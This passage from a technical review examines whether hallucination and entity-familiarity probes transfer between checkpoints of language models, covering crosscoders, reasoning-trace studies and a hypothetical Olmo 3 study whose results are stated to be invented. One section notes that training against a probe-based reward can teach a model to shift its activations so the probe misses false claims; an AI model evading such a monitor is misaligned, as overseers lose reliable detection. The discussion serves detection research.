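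The maps needed fairly little text. With LLaVA as the source model and the dataset's answers as the text, 100 responses gave a mean F1 of 78.5%, 5,000 gave 84.8% and all 80,667 gave 85.2%. The kind of map mattered far more than the amount of text. On one target, the ridge map, which matches the models' activations word by word, reached an AUROC of 0.899. An earlier method, which aligns the models' main directions of variation, reached only 0.516, so anyone who had tried only that method would have concluded that the signal was absent.

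Ridge maps work even between models that never shared weights, so a successful map within a matched triple doesn't prove that the later checkpoint inherited its signal from the earlier one. The text used to align the models in this study also contained hallucinated answers, though without their labels, so neutral text might not work as well. Measures of overall similarity can't replace testing whether a detector transfers. *CHORD* compares which examples are close neighbours in each model, but it still measures transfer separately in each direction because similar neighbourhoods don't guarantee that a detector will work.

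### Crosscoders and their false reports of absence

A map tests a signal that researchers already have. Model diffing instead searches for whatever differs between two models, often with a crosscoder, the kind of sparse autoencoder that several checkpoints share. For a base and a chat model, latent j has a single activation fⱼ on a given text but two directions, d_base and d_chat. If a latent's base direction has a length near zero and its chat direction doesn't, researchers call the latent chat-only. The usual score is

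½[1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

which is 1 for a chat-only latent, 0 for a base-only latent and 0.5 for an equally shared one. As *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out, standard crosscoders assign these labels only after training, from the lengths alone.

Crosscoder labels such as "chat-only" are often wrong. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a standard crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It produced 3,176 latents labelled chat-only, but most of them describe something the base model also represents.

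They trace the errors to the penalty that keeps the number of active latents small. For each latent, this penalty is fⱼ(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖), the activation times the summed lengths of the base and chat directions. If a concept contributes only weakly to the base model, the penalty can push its base direction to zero, which they call complete shrinkage. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only and a chat-only latent. With an activation of 3 and directions of length 1, the penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 for the shared latent and 3 + 3 = 6 for the two separate latents, so it doesn't favor the shared latent, which is the correct description. They found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine above 0.9.

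One correction, latent scaling, checks each suspect latent afterwards. It finds the multiple β of the latent's chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations, does the same for the chat model's activations, and divides the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 confirms that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 shows that both models have it. The other correction, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a fixed number of active latents for each batch of text. Two latents then count twice as much toward that number as one, and most of the chat-only latents in the resulting crosscoder passed the latent scaling check. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adopts BatchTopK for the same reason.

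BatchTopK has the opposite bias. It selects a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model, so the crosscoder may miss something new. A variant without this bias found more chat-only latents, but more of them were false.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect the chat model's predictions. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. Near the start of a response, the half of the latents ranked as most chat-specific in the BatchTopK crosscoder closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, compared with 6% for the other half. In the standard crosscoder, the ranking by length did not identify the more important latents.

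Some of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents represent refusals, false statements by the user and the limits of the model's knowledge. These are natural candidates for the entity signal, but finding the signal among them wouldn't show that the base model lacks it, because a crosscoder doesn't distinguish a newly learned latent from an old one that chat training has made active in new contexts. Also, 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the chat template's tokens.

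### Are reasoning features absent from base models?

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) make a strong claim of absence in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of the Llama 3.1 8B model that DeepSeek distilled for reasoning. They looked for latents that are active around ten words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", and judged 46 to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Steering with the most effective one raised the score on a mathematics competition from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30.

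To find out when these latents arose, they trained an autoencoder on the base model with ordinary text, then trained it further with reasoning text, the reasoning model's activations, or both. They counted a latent as present if at least one direction in the new autoencoder had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with it.

| Model and text | Share of the 46 latents present |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 0% |
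| Base model, reasoning text | 4% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning text (two training orders) | 60% and 51% |

The third row limits what can be concluded from the first. The reasoning model has these directions, since the researchers found them there, but the autoencoder recovered none of them from ordinary text. A score of 0% on ordinary text is therefore not evidence that a model lacks them. The last row gives a ceiling for recovery, because the method missed 40% to 49% of the latents even with the right model and the right text.

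The fair comparison is between the two models on reasoning text, 4% against 51% or 60%. This difference is real, but a rotation could cause it. The threshold, a cosine of 0.7, corresponds to about 46 degrees, and in the two-dimensional example a frozen probe at that angle would still have an AUROC of 0.84. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold may miss rotated features. Ward and colleagues took backtracking directions from this base model and its distilled version, and the two had a cosine of about 0.74, barely above the threshold. The base model's direction still worked in the reasoning model.

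It is also unclear whether latents like these represent reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took candidates from several autoencoders, including this one, and inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each candidate into ordinary web text. This clearly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the set-up. In the distilled Llama model, it did so for 77% with one reasoning dataset and 59% with the other. They then had a language model write counterexamples for 248 of the remaining candidates, and none met their criteria for a reasoning feature.

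Ma and colleagues chose their candidates by a different score, so those candidates may not include the 46. They also grant that a model may spread reasoning over many latents, which their tests would not detect. Still, a latent that responds to words like "wait" would naturally be missing from a base model that rarely writes them in this way, whether or not that model can represent doubt. A hallucination study has the same problem if it finds a "signal of ignorance" by comparing refusals with answers. The signal may only detect the wording of a refusal, and its absence from the base model would then not show whether that model recognises unknown names.

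### From a signal to a mechanism

Researchers still have to intervene in the target on whatever the search finds. If the signal was relocated, they can ablate it at the new site and count refusals. If it was rotated, they can steer with the mapped direction and compare the effect with that of the native direction. With an orthogonal map Q from target to source, the source's direction d becomes Qᵀd in the target. With a ridge map W, Wᵀd gives probe weights, which may be a poor steering direction, so it is safer to fit a second map from source to target and apply it to d.

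The table applies when the frozen probe has failed in a large enough sample, except for the fourth row, which applies when the probe works on knowledge labels.

| Result in the target | Conclusion | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A refitted probe works at the original site, and the frozen probe works after mapping | Rotated | Steer with the mapped direction and compare it with the native one |
| A refitted probe works at the original site, but the frozen probe fails after a map that transfers a control property | The target probably separates the names by a different cue | Compare the refitted probe with a text-only classifier |
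| Probes fail at the original site but work at another one, on names not used in the search | Relocated | Ablate the signal at the new site |
| The frozen probe separates known from unknown names, but intervening on the signal no longer changes the answers as it did in the source | Readout change | Patch the name and the later tokens separately, at many layers |
| No probe works at any site searched, and the positive controls succeed | Not found at these sites with these methods | Try more labels, other positions and nonlinear probes before calling it absent |

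## Hallucination probes on reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning

Researchers have to search more positions for the entity signal in a reasoning model than in an instruct model, because the signal could also appear in the written reasoning, or trace. If someone asks when Wilson Brown was born, a reasoning model might first write that he was born on 4 May 1988, then write that it probably doesn't know of any such player, and finally decline to answer. The hallucination would then be only in the trace.

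### What happens to false claims in a trace

*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed individual claims through reasoning traces. The questions were about the documents that define internet protocols, so every claim could be checked. When a question contained no false information but still led to a hallucinated answer, the trace averaged 53 claims, 6.7 of them false. The model adopted 46% of its own errors, corrected 42% and rejected the rest.

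Correcting a claim in a reasoning trace doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When Lu and colleagues edited traces that had led to hallucinations, the model accepted 72% of the edits, but only 22.5% of them reversed the hallucination. Edits near the beginning of a trace had more influence than later ones.

A model's final answer can also differ from its reasoning trace. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked a model who founded the jazz band the Red Hot Peppers. Its trace settled on Freddie Keppard, but its answer named Fred Hager. The study's answer key also gives Keppard, although the band was Jelly Roll Morton's. Comparing the answer with the trace reveals the mismatch, but finding that both names are wrong requires checking each claim separately.

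### Four reading points and their labels

A probe can read a reasoning model at four useful points, and each needs its own label.

| Reading point | Token to read | Label |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | The last token before the trace begins | Whether this checkpoint can recall the fact, or the share of repeated runs that end in a wrong answer |
| Claim in the trace | The last token of the claim | Whether the claim is true, and whether the trace later keeps, corrects or drops it |
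| End of thinking | The last token before the marker that closes the trace | Whether the trace's conclusion is right, wrong or "I don't know" |
| Answer | The last token of the name or date | Right, wrong or declined, and whether it matches the trace |

If researchers gave every token the final answer's label, Wilson Brown's invented birth date would count as "not hallucinated", because the model eventually declined to answer. Repeated claims in the trace also need care, because after the first mention a probe may only be recognising a false statement already in the text.

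At the end of the prompt, the activation is the same whether the run ends well or badly, because the model has not yet written anything. Suppose half the questions lead to a wrong answer in 70% of runs and the other half in 30%. Even a probe that identifies the two groups perfectly can only reach an AUROC of

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.42/2 = 0.70

for individual runs. By the end of thinking, the trace has often settled the answer, so a probe there could come close to 1. A rise in AUROC between the two points therefore doesn't show that the signal grew stronger. Predicting each question's error rate is a fairer task for a probe at the end of the prompt.

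### Two studies from May 2025

Yao and colleagues measured accuracy on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. They concluded that SFT followed by reinforcement learning reduces hallucination, while either stage alone increases it. The table shows eight of their twelve comparisons, with the lineage of each pair.

| Reasoning model | Compared with | Lineage | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
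| DeepSeek-R1 (SFT and RL) | DeepSeek-V3 | Both descend from V3's base | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking on (SFT and RL) | The same model, thinking off | Same weights | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| GLM-Z1 32B (SFT and RL) | GLM-4 32B Base | Base and descendant | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| MiMo 7B RL-Zero (RL only) | MiMo 7B Base | Base and descendant | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
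| DeepMath-Zero (RL only) | Qwen2.5 7B | Base and descendant | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| DAPO Qwen 32B (RL only) | Qwen2.5 32B | Base and descendant | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B (SFT only) | Llama 3.1 8B | Base and descendant | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B (SFT only) | Qwen2.5 14B | Base and descendant | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |

The evidence that the full pipeline helps is weaker than it looks. The fourth comparison of that kind, not in the table, also lacks the right base model, which its developers never released. Only the GLM 32B pair compares a reasoning model with the base it came from. Its gain on SimpleQA is about one standard error, although its gain on TriviaQA is too large to be due to chance.

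The losses after reinforcement learning alone come from clean pairs, but lower accuracy doesn't always mean more hallucination. DeepMath-Zero sometimes repeated the same thought until it reached its length limit, and the study counted such runs as hallucinations. The study's judge found this repetition in 14.7% of the model's wrong outputs on TriviaQA. If none of those runs reached an answer, they would account for about 10 points of the 20-point fall in accuracy.

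Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found that reasoning models hallucinated more than their non-reasoning counterparts on TruthfulQA and two other tests. They argue that rewarding only the final answer contributes to this. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its reward is always 0, so training never pushes it towards another answer.

Their comparisons provide less evidence about the effect of reasoning training than Yao and colleagues' do. They compare distilled Qwen models with Qwen2.5 Instruct, and a distilled Llama model with Llama 3.1 Instruct. At 14 billion parameters, the distilled and instruct Qwen models both started from the Qwen2.5 base, but neither was trained from the other. At 7 and 1.5 billion, DeepSeek started from Qwen's mathematics models, so the common ancestor is further back. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 also share pretrained weights but are not consecutive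 checkpoints, and the same is true of Qwen2.5 32B Instruct and QwQ 32B.

This matters because instruction tuning can itself improve the score. DPO, for example, raised Tülu 3's TruthfulQA score by 9 points. A model distilled straight from a base never received Qwen's or Meta's own instruction tuning, so it could do worse than the instruct model even if learning to reason did no harm. Comparing the distilled model with its base, as Yao and colleagues did, would settle this. Most of their distilled models were less accurate than their bases, so distillation probably reduces factual accuracy somewhat, but the size of that effect can't be determined from Li and Ng's gaps.

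### The evidence in 2026

Results from newer studies are more mixed. *PhantomBench* (2026) is the closest to the running example because its questions concern things that don't exist. Reasoning models were more likely to abstain when asked whether such a thing existed, but hallucinated much more on other kinds of question. A larger reasoning budget did not raise the hallucination rate. The open model GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated less at the medium reasoning setting than at low, though at medium and high it often ran past the token limit.

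Other studies turn thinking on and off in one model, which keeps the weights fixed. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks answers against a reference world whose facts are all known. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions about what it could read directly from the context, but rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about what would happen next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. Thinking made almost no difference on questions about uncertainty.

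*TRAPSBench* (2026) tests models on questions about videos, including unanswerable ones. Thinking made Gemini 2.5 Flash recognise 4 to 13 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions. The effect differed between models, and *TRAPSBench* attributes the difference to how developers trained the reasoning.

Thinking raised Qwen3 32B's accuracy on TriviaQA by 4 points in Yao and colleagues' test, but that net gain doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction. Thinking could have corrected 6% of the answers and made 2% wrong, or corrected 14% and made 10% wrong. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) counts the two kinds of change separately in Qwen3 models and calls the newly wrong answers thinking-induced hallucinations. These are especially useful for studying a mechanism because the model answers correctly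 without a reasoning trace, so it evidently has the fact.

Reinforcement learning can make long answers more factual. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) checked long answers from Olmo 3 7B Instruct and found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raised the share of claims that a source supported. But RLVR lowered the same family's score on PopQA, which asks for single facts. A model can do better in long answers by choosing safer claims, but it can't do this when a question asks for one birth date.

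### The entity signal in Qwen3.6

Vicentino looked in Qwen3.6 27B, a reasoning-tuned model, for the entity signal that Ferrando and colleagues described. The signal was strongest in the middle layers, as in Gemma 2.

| Method | AUROC for known and unknown entities | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best single latent, layer 31 | 0.814 | 0.731 to 0.898 |
| Difference of means | 0.859 | not given |
| Linear probe, layer 32 | 0.887 | 0.823 to 0.941 |

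Vicentino treats the latent and the probe as statistically indistinguishable. With intervals this wide, the latent could be considerably worse, so the result doesn't show that the two are equally good.

Steering the latent did not improve the model's refusals, so Vicentino ablated 200 latents together, about 0.3% of the dictionary. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of ablating random latents, but the ablation made the model hallucinate more. When a Claude model judged the answers about known entities, the share that were wrong rose from 62% to 77%, and the share that were right fell from 8% to 0%. Without these judgments, the effect could have been mistaken for successful control of the model's calibration, because a comparison with random latents can show that an effect is specific to the chosen latents but not that it is the intended one.

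The starting figures are also strange because the model answers correctly about only 8% of "known" entities. The labels may therefore reflect how famous the entities are more than what this checkpoint can recall.

The abstract reports no test on a matched base model. The result is evidence that a similar signal occurs in another model family and in a model with reasoning training. It doesn't show that the signal came from pretraining or persisted through reinforcement learning. Showing either would require running the same probe on an earlier checkpoint.

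Yao and colleagues compared probes before and after reasoning training. They trained the probes at the last token of the question to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and concluded that reinforcement learning alone, like SFT alone, erases part of the model's uncertainty signal. But the table of probe accuracies in the May 2025 version seems to contain the wrong numbers, so it isn't evidence that the signal disappeared. Nine of the ten accuracies are identical to the models' own accuracies on TriviaQA. One is 15.5%, and a binary classifier with that accuracy would be right 84.5% of the time if its predictions were reversed.

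### Detectors for wrong reasoning

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, built a detector specifically for traces. The work appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*. It uses a measure they call the Reasoning Score. At several late layers, they convert the activation into next-token probabilities, as if the model ended at that layer, and compare them with the probabilities from the final layer. The score of a reasoning step is

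R = average of JSD(q_final, q_j) over the step's tokens and the chosen layers j

where q_j is the distribution at layer j and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. With only two possible tokens, for example, the distributions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.31 bits apart.

Sun and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign of deeper reasoning, because it means the late layers are still changing the prediction. To test this, they added irrelevant phrases to school mathematics problems. Steps where the phrases misled the model scored lower than other steps. This result fits their interpretation, but the late layers could also change a prediction while doing something that has little to do with reasoning, such as choosing between two wordings.

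The detector combines four quantities: the average score, how much the score varies over the early steps, how strongly later steps attend to earlier ones with unusually low or high scores, and whether the score rises with perplexity (how improbable the text is under the model's own predictions). The table shows the detector's AUROC on traces from the R1-distilled Qwen 7B model.

| Method | Mathematics | Science | Multi-step factual questions |
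|---|---|---|---|
| Detector based on the Reasoning Score | 0.798 | 0.653 | 0.736 |
| GPT-4o reading the trace | 0.751 | 0.705 | 0.712 |
| Length of the trace | 0.535 | 0.551 | 0.582 |

On the 14-billion-parameter model, the detector scored between 0.73 and 0.76. It clearly measures more than length. GPT-4o did better than the detector on the smaller model's science traces. Both models learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on R1's output and had no reinforcement learning of their own, so the results don't show how reinforcement learning affects the score. The study also has no matched base or instruct model for comparison.

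The detector also targets a different failure from the entity signal, namely faulty reasoning. A model can invent Wilson Brown's birth date in a single step without reasoning incorrectly, just as it can recall LeBron James's in a single step. The Reasoning Score might be low in both cases. A study of reasoning models should label the first false step as a wrong inference or a false recollection, and report the detector's accuracy on each.

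*Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that probes behave differently on reasoning problems and factual questions. The team trained probes on seven related Qwen2.5 7B models to predict the correct answer to a question at successive points in the reasoning trace. Probe accuracy changed substantially as the models reasoned through logic puzzles and mathematics, but hardly changed on HaluEval, a set of factual questions. We would expect this if reasoning can work out a solution but can't supply a missing fact. However, probes on the base model were only about 60% accurate on HaluEval, where guessing gives 50%, so the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a modest change.

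### Does one signal last until the end of thinking?

A model's activations could indicate at the end of the prompt that Wilson Brown is an unknown name, but stop indicating this while the model writes. Researchers can test this by treating the two points as they would two checkpoints. They train a probe at each point to separate known from unknown names, apply it unchanged at the other point, and compare it with a probe refitted there. The labels must be the same at both points, so they should be based on whether the model knows the entity, not on how a particular run turned out.

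Zhang and colleagues came close to this test, but they refitted their probes before and after the trace. For each question, they compared the probabilities that the two probes gave to the correct answer. These correlated at 0.13 to 0.30 in the instruct model and 0.05 to 0.29 in a model distilled from R1. Probe scores from before the trace also barely predicted whether the model would answer correctly, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.59, compared with 0.62 to 0.90 after the trace.

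They conclude that reasoning replaces the initial state instead of refining it. This is plausible for mathematics and logic, but noisy probes also produce low correlations, just as noisy estimates lower the cosine between two checkpoints' directions. The base model's probe was only about 60% accurate on the hardest puzzles before the trace. Training two probes on separate halves of the data at the same reading point, then correlating them, would show how high a correlation the noise allows.

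If a frozen probe fails and a refitted one works, the signal may have changed direction in the model's activations, or the refitted probe may be detecting words in the reasoning trace, such as expressions of doubt. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% of responses, compared with 4% to 28% for other models. In Lu and colleagues' traces, words such as "perhaps" appeared an average of 37 times before a hallucinated answer and 17 times before a correct one. Part of that gap comes from differences in trace length, but these words were still 1.6 times as frequent per token before hallucinated answers.

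Probes applied at the end of thinking therefore need a text-only classifier on the trace as a control. A stronger test would swap the traces, pairing a question about LeBron James with a trace full of doubt and a question about Wilson Brown with a confident one, with the names changed to match. The probe is detecting something like the original entity signal if its score depends on the name, and the text of the trace if its score depends on the doubt expressed there.

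### Separating reinforcement learning, distillation and length

A finished reasoning model has usually been trained on another model's reasoning traces, undergone reinforcement learning, and learned to write long outputs. Researchers can use the Olmo 3 branches to examine these three changes separately.

| Comparison | What it tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Base and RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning without example traces | RL-Zero reasons much less well than Think |
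| Base and Think SFT | Learning from other models' traces | The data also teach new facts and a chat format |
| Think DPO and Think | Reinforcement learning after example traces | The signal may already have changed |
| Think with a normal and an empty trace | Writing the trace, with the weights fixed | The model never trained on empty traces |
| Two checkpoints reading one trace | The weights, with the text fixed | The trace may be unnatural for one of them |

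Karouzos and colleagues count six RL-Zero models, including two later versions that trained for longer on mathematics and code. If a probe fails on all six, the subject they were rewarded on is unlikely to be the cause. Think and Instruct also go through the same kind of reinforcement learning, so researchers can compare its effects on a model that writes long traces and one that answers directly.

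Small weight changes in an RL-Zero model do not guarantee that a signal survives. DeepMath-Zero's feed-forward weights changed about 29 times less on average than those of the distilled Qwen 14B model, but its accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 20 points, compared with 6 for the distilled model.

Comparing only the finished Think and Instruct models would also be misleading. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the Olmo 3 7B checkpoints gave unsafe answers, which is a different property from hallucination. On one test, the final Think model gave unsafe answers in 7.6% of cases and the final Instruct model in 3.9%. After SFT the rates were already 8.9% and 3.0%, so the gap existed before reinforcement learning and narrowed afterwards. The paper warns that the branches' data and objectives differ too much to attribute the gap to reasoning.

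Giving different models the same reasoning trace shows whether a difference between them at the end of thinking comes from their weights or from the text they wrote. Zhang and colleagues gave the instruct model traces written by the base and distilled models. Its probe accuracy was then closer to that of the model that wrote the trace than to its own usual accuracy. Rows of dots, repeated questions and traces about unrelated problems brought no improvement, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. Even the base model's activations became more informative when it was given traces by DeepSeek-R1.

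These were reasoning tasks, but the same problem could affect a hallucination probe. If the probe works at the end of thinking in Think but fails in Instruct, the cause may be the text Think generated. Researchers can test this by running both checkpoints on both traces, as with fixed answers. For the entity signal, it is simpler to read the activation at "Brown" in the question, which the trace can't affect.

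### When a probe supplies the reward

Developers can also use an internal score to train the model. Sun and colleagues added the Reasoning Score to the reward for correct answers. At each step, the model receives an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s and s′ are the states before and after the step, γ is a discount factor, and Φ is −αR up to a threshold and 0 above it. The constant α sets the weight of the score. The threshold is there to avoid rewarding excessive deliberation. In theory this bonus doesn't change which behaviour is best, because the terms cancel over a complete trace. It does change which steps receive credit during training, so a model that never reaches the optimum may still learn to produce steps that score well.

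A distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus answered 41.4% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 35.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. It also solved one more of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition. These accuracy gains don't show whether the Reasoning Score still identifies hallucinated steps in the trained model.

A model can earn a better score from a hallucination probe in two ways. It can make fewer false claims, or it can change its activations or wording so that the probe misses them. Suppose that before training, 300 of 1,000 claims are false, and the probe flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. That gives 240 + 70 = 310 flags. After training there are 170:

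| What training did | False claims | Share of them flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the model more truthful | 100 | 80% | 80 + 90 = 170 |
| Made the probe less sensitive | 300 | 33% | 100 + 70 = 170 |

The number of flags can't distinguish the two. Researchers need to check a new sample of the trained model's claims against outside sources and recalculate the probe's accuracy from those labels. Refitting the probe can then show whether the activations still separate true claims from false ones along another direction.

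Li and Ng's training method avoids part of this problem because its reward doesn't come from activations. A separate language model compares each sentence of the trace with evidence and scores the sentence 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Training therefore doesn't directly reward the trained model for evading a probe. The trained model can still learn to satisfy the checker, and its activations can still change, so even a probe that wasn't used in training needs fresh labels afterwards.

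## A complete study of one hallucination claim on Olmo 3

This worked example describes a hypothetical study with invented results. The study tests the claim that a signal at the last token of a person's name controls whether Olmo 3 7B invents an answer about that person or says it doesn't know.

### Checkpoints and contrasts

The researchers find the signal's direction in Base and test it in five later checkpoints. Before they start, they choose Base versus the finished Think model as the main comparison. If it shows a change, the other comparisons help identify the training stage responsible.

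| Contrast | Question |
|---|---|
| Base and Think (main) | Does the mechanism still work in the finished reasoning model? |
| Base and Think SFT | Does training on written-out reasoning change it? |
| Think SFT and Think DPO | Do the preference pairs change it? |
| Think DPO and Think | Does reinforcement learning change it after the other two stages? |
| Base and RL-Zero | Is reinforcement learning alone enough to change it? |
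| Think SFT and Instruct | Does retraining the model to answer directly change it? |

For RL-Zero they use the Mix version because its rewards cover the same four areas as Think's (mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat). Ettinger and colleagues report that the released Think SFT checkpoint is a weighted average of two runs with different learning rates, so comparing it with Base includes the effect of that averaging.

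Refusals may well become more common at SFT, because about 0.5% of the Think SFT examples (10,227 of 2.27 million) come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with. The listed sources for reinforcement learning don't include CoCoNot, although the Tülu 3 conversations among them may contain some of it.

### Real and invented people

The study uses only questions about people (players, writers, musicians and actors). *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) found that Gemma 4 12B declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their occupation, but only 3% of questions about cities. An ablation might therefore have almost no refusals to remove on questions about cities.

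A real person counts as known to a checkpoint if it gets at least two facts about them right, the rule Ferrando and colleagues used. The study keeps only people who meet this rule on all six checkpoints, because recall changes between stages (Think's PopQA score is 20.8 after SFT, 24.7 after DPO and 23.7 at the end). The design needs 320 such people per occupation. If one candidate in ten qualifies, that means testing 3,200 candidates per occupation, which seems feasible because Ferrando and colleagues collected 7,487 players from Wikidata.

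The researchers pair each known person with an invented one, such as LeBron James with Wilson Brown, and ask the same question about both. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) also substituted synthetic names for real ones, and its probes reliably separated the two. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) provides good evidence for using the same question. In Qwen3 4B, directions computed from such pairs had consistently larger effects on refusals than directions computed from separately collected question sets.

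The researchers search Olmo's pretraining and post-training data for every invented name and discard any that occur. They also match the names in each pair by number of tokens. But a classifier that used only short letter sequences could still pick out the invented names among Brzezinka's token-matched names, with an AUROC of 0.786. The researchers therefore replace the invented names that such a classifier identifies most easily until its AUROC falls below 0.65.

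An invented name can still differ from a real one in ways unrelated to knowledge. The study therefore adds 512 obscure real people about whom every checkpoint gets every fact wrong. If the signal reflects knowledge, they should score close to the invented people.

### Splitting the names and asking the questions

The 1,280 pairs are divided in the proportions that Ferrando and colleagues used:

- 640 source pairs, for computing each checkpoint's direction and choosing the layer
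- 128 tuning pairs, for setting the steering strength and checking the set-up
- 512 test pairs, which stay unused until the researchers have fixed everything else

No first name or surname appears in more than one set. When Brzezinka moved probes between Polish and English questions about the same people and places, the probes kept at least 96% of their AUROC. When the questions used new names, the probes for the two Gemma models kept only 74% to 93% of their AUROC.

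The base checkpoint needs a prompt that elicits "I don't know" as an answer. The prompt begins with an instruction modelled on *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tells models to state that they cannot answer if they don't know enough about an entity. Six answered questions follow in mixed order, three about real people with correct answers and three about invented people with the answer "I don't know". Every checkpoint gets the same examples.

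Base and RL-Zero receive this as plain text. Ettinger and colleagues found that simple prompts worked much better than chat-style templates for reinforcement learning from the base model. The other checkpoints receive it in both plain text and their chat template, and a verdict requires the results from both formats to agree. Think also runs once with an empty reasoning section.

Each checkpoint answers every question three times. A judge model first checks whether a reply declines to answer and, if it doesn't, whether the answer is correct. The order matters because Brzezinka's judge marked about 88% of Gemma's explicit refusals as factually correct. Replies that reach the length limit form a separate category.

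### Predictions, margins and stopping rule

The researchers compute one difference-of-means direction per checkpoint and use it for both probing and steering. They cross-validate on Base's source pairs, choose the earliest layer whose AUROC is within 0.01 of the best, and use that layer in every checkpoint. The main interventions act only at the last token of the name, because the claim is about that token. Brzezinka steered at every token, and points out that this does not show that the model's normal processing of the prompt leads to the refusal.

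If the mechanism transfers to a later checkpoint, the researchers predict three results:

1. Base's frozen probe is equivalent to a refitted one. The 90% interval for the difference between their AUROCs lies within ±0.03, and both probes beat the text classifier by at least 0.10.
2. Ablating Base's direction reduces refusals about invented people. The ablation gives every name the same average value along the direction, and the 95% interval for the fall lies entirely above 10 percentage points.
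3. Adding Base's direction makes the checkpoint decline questions about known people. The increase is at least 70% of the native direction's and larger than that of any of 99 random directions.

An intervention has no meaningful effect if its 90% interval lies within ±5 points. Any result between these limits is inconclusive.

The 0.03 margin is about a tenth of the probe's expected advantage over the text classifier. With 512 pairs, the equivalence test has an 83% chance of passing if both AUROCs are 0.90 and their correlation is 0.5. A sample of that size is also enough to estimate a 20-point fall in refusals to within about 4 points.

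The steering strength is the highest at which no more than 10% of replies collapse into repetition or nonsense. Itai and colleagues used the same 10% level to flag settings. The limit also applies to the random directions. In Brzezinka's experiment, the strength that made Gemma decline every question about known athletes turned all the replies into nonsense when applied along random directions. This shows that the familiarity direction is unusual, but not how often the model would decline if steering along a random direction left its replies coherent.

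The researchers open the test set only if Base passes two checks on the tuning pairs. Its refusal rate must be at least 30 points higher for invented people than for known ones, and ablating its own direction must reduce refusals by at least 10 points. If either check fails, they revise the prompt or stop. They run each planned test once on the test set and add no names afterwards. If the frozen probe fails, they try an orthogonal map fitted on neutral text, then probes refitted at every layer on the last token of the name and the last token of the prompt. If those fail too, they stop and report that they did not find the signal at these sites.

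### Three invented outcomes

The table shows invented results for Base and three possible outcomes for Think. The text classifier's AUROC is 0.62 throughout. Changes in refusals are in percentage points.

| Result on the test set | Base | Think: everything replicates | Think: a map is needed | Think: answers don't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the native probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
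| AUROC of Base's frozen probe | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| AUROC of Base's probe after mapping | – | – | 0.89 | – |
| Invented people declined, no intervention | 64% | 58% | 55% | 6% |
| Fall after ablating Base's direction | 27 | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| Fall after ablating the native direction | 27 | 24 | 23 | 1 |
| Fall after ablating the mapped direction | – | – | 21 | – |
| Rise for known people, Base's direction added | 39 | 38 | 4 | 2 |
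| Rise for known people, native direction added | 39 | 41 | 40 | 3 |
| Rise for known people, mapped direction added | – | – | 36 | – |
| Largest rise from 99 random directions | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

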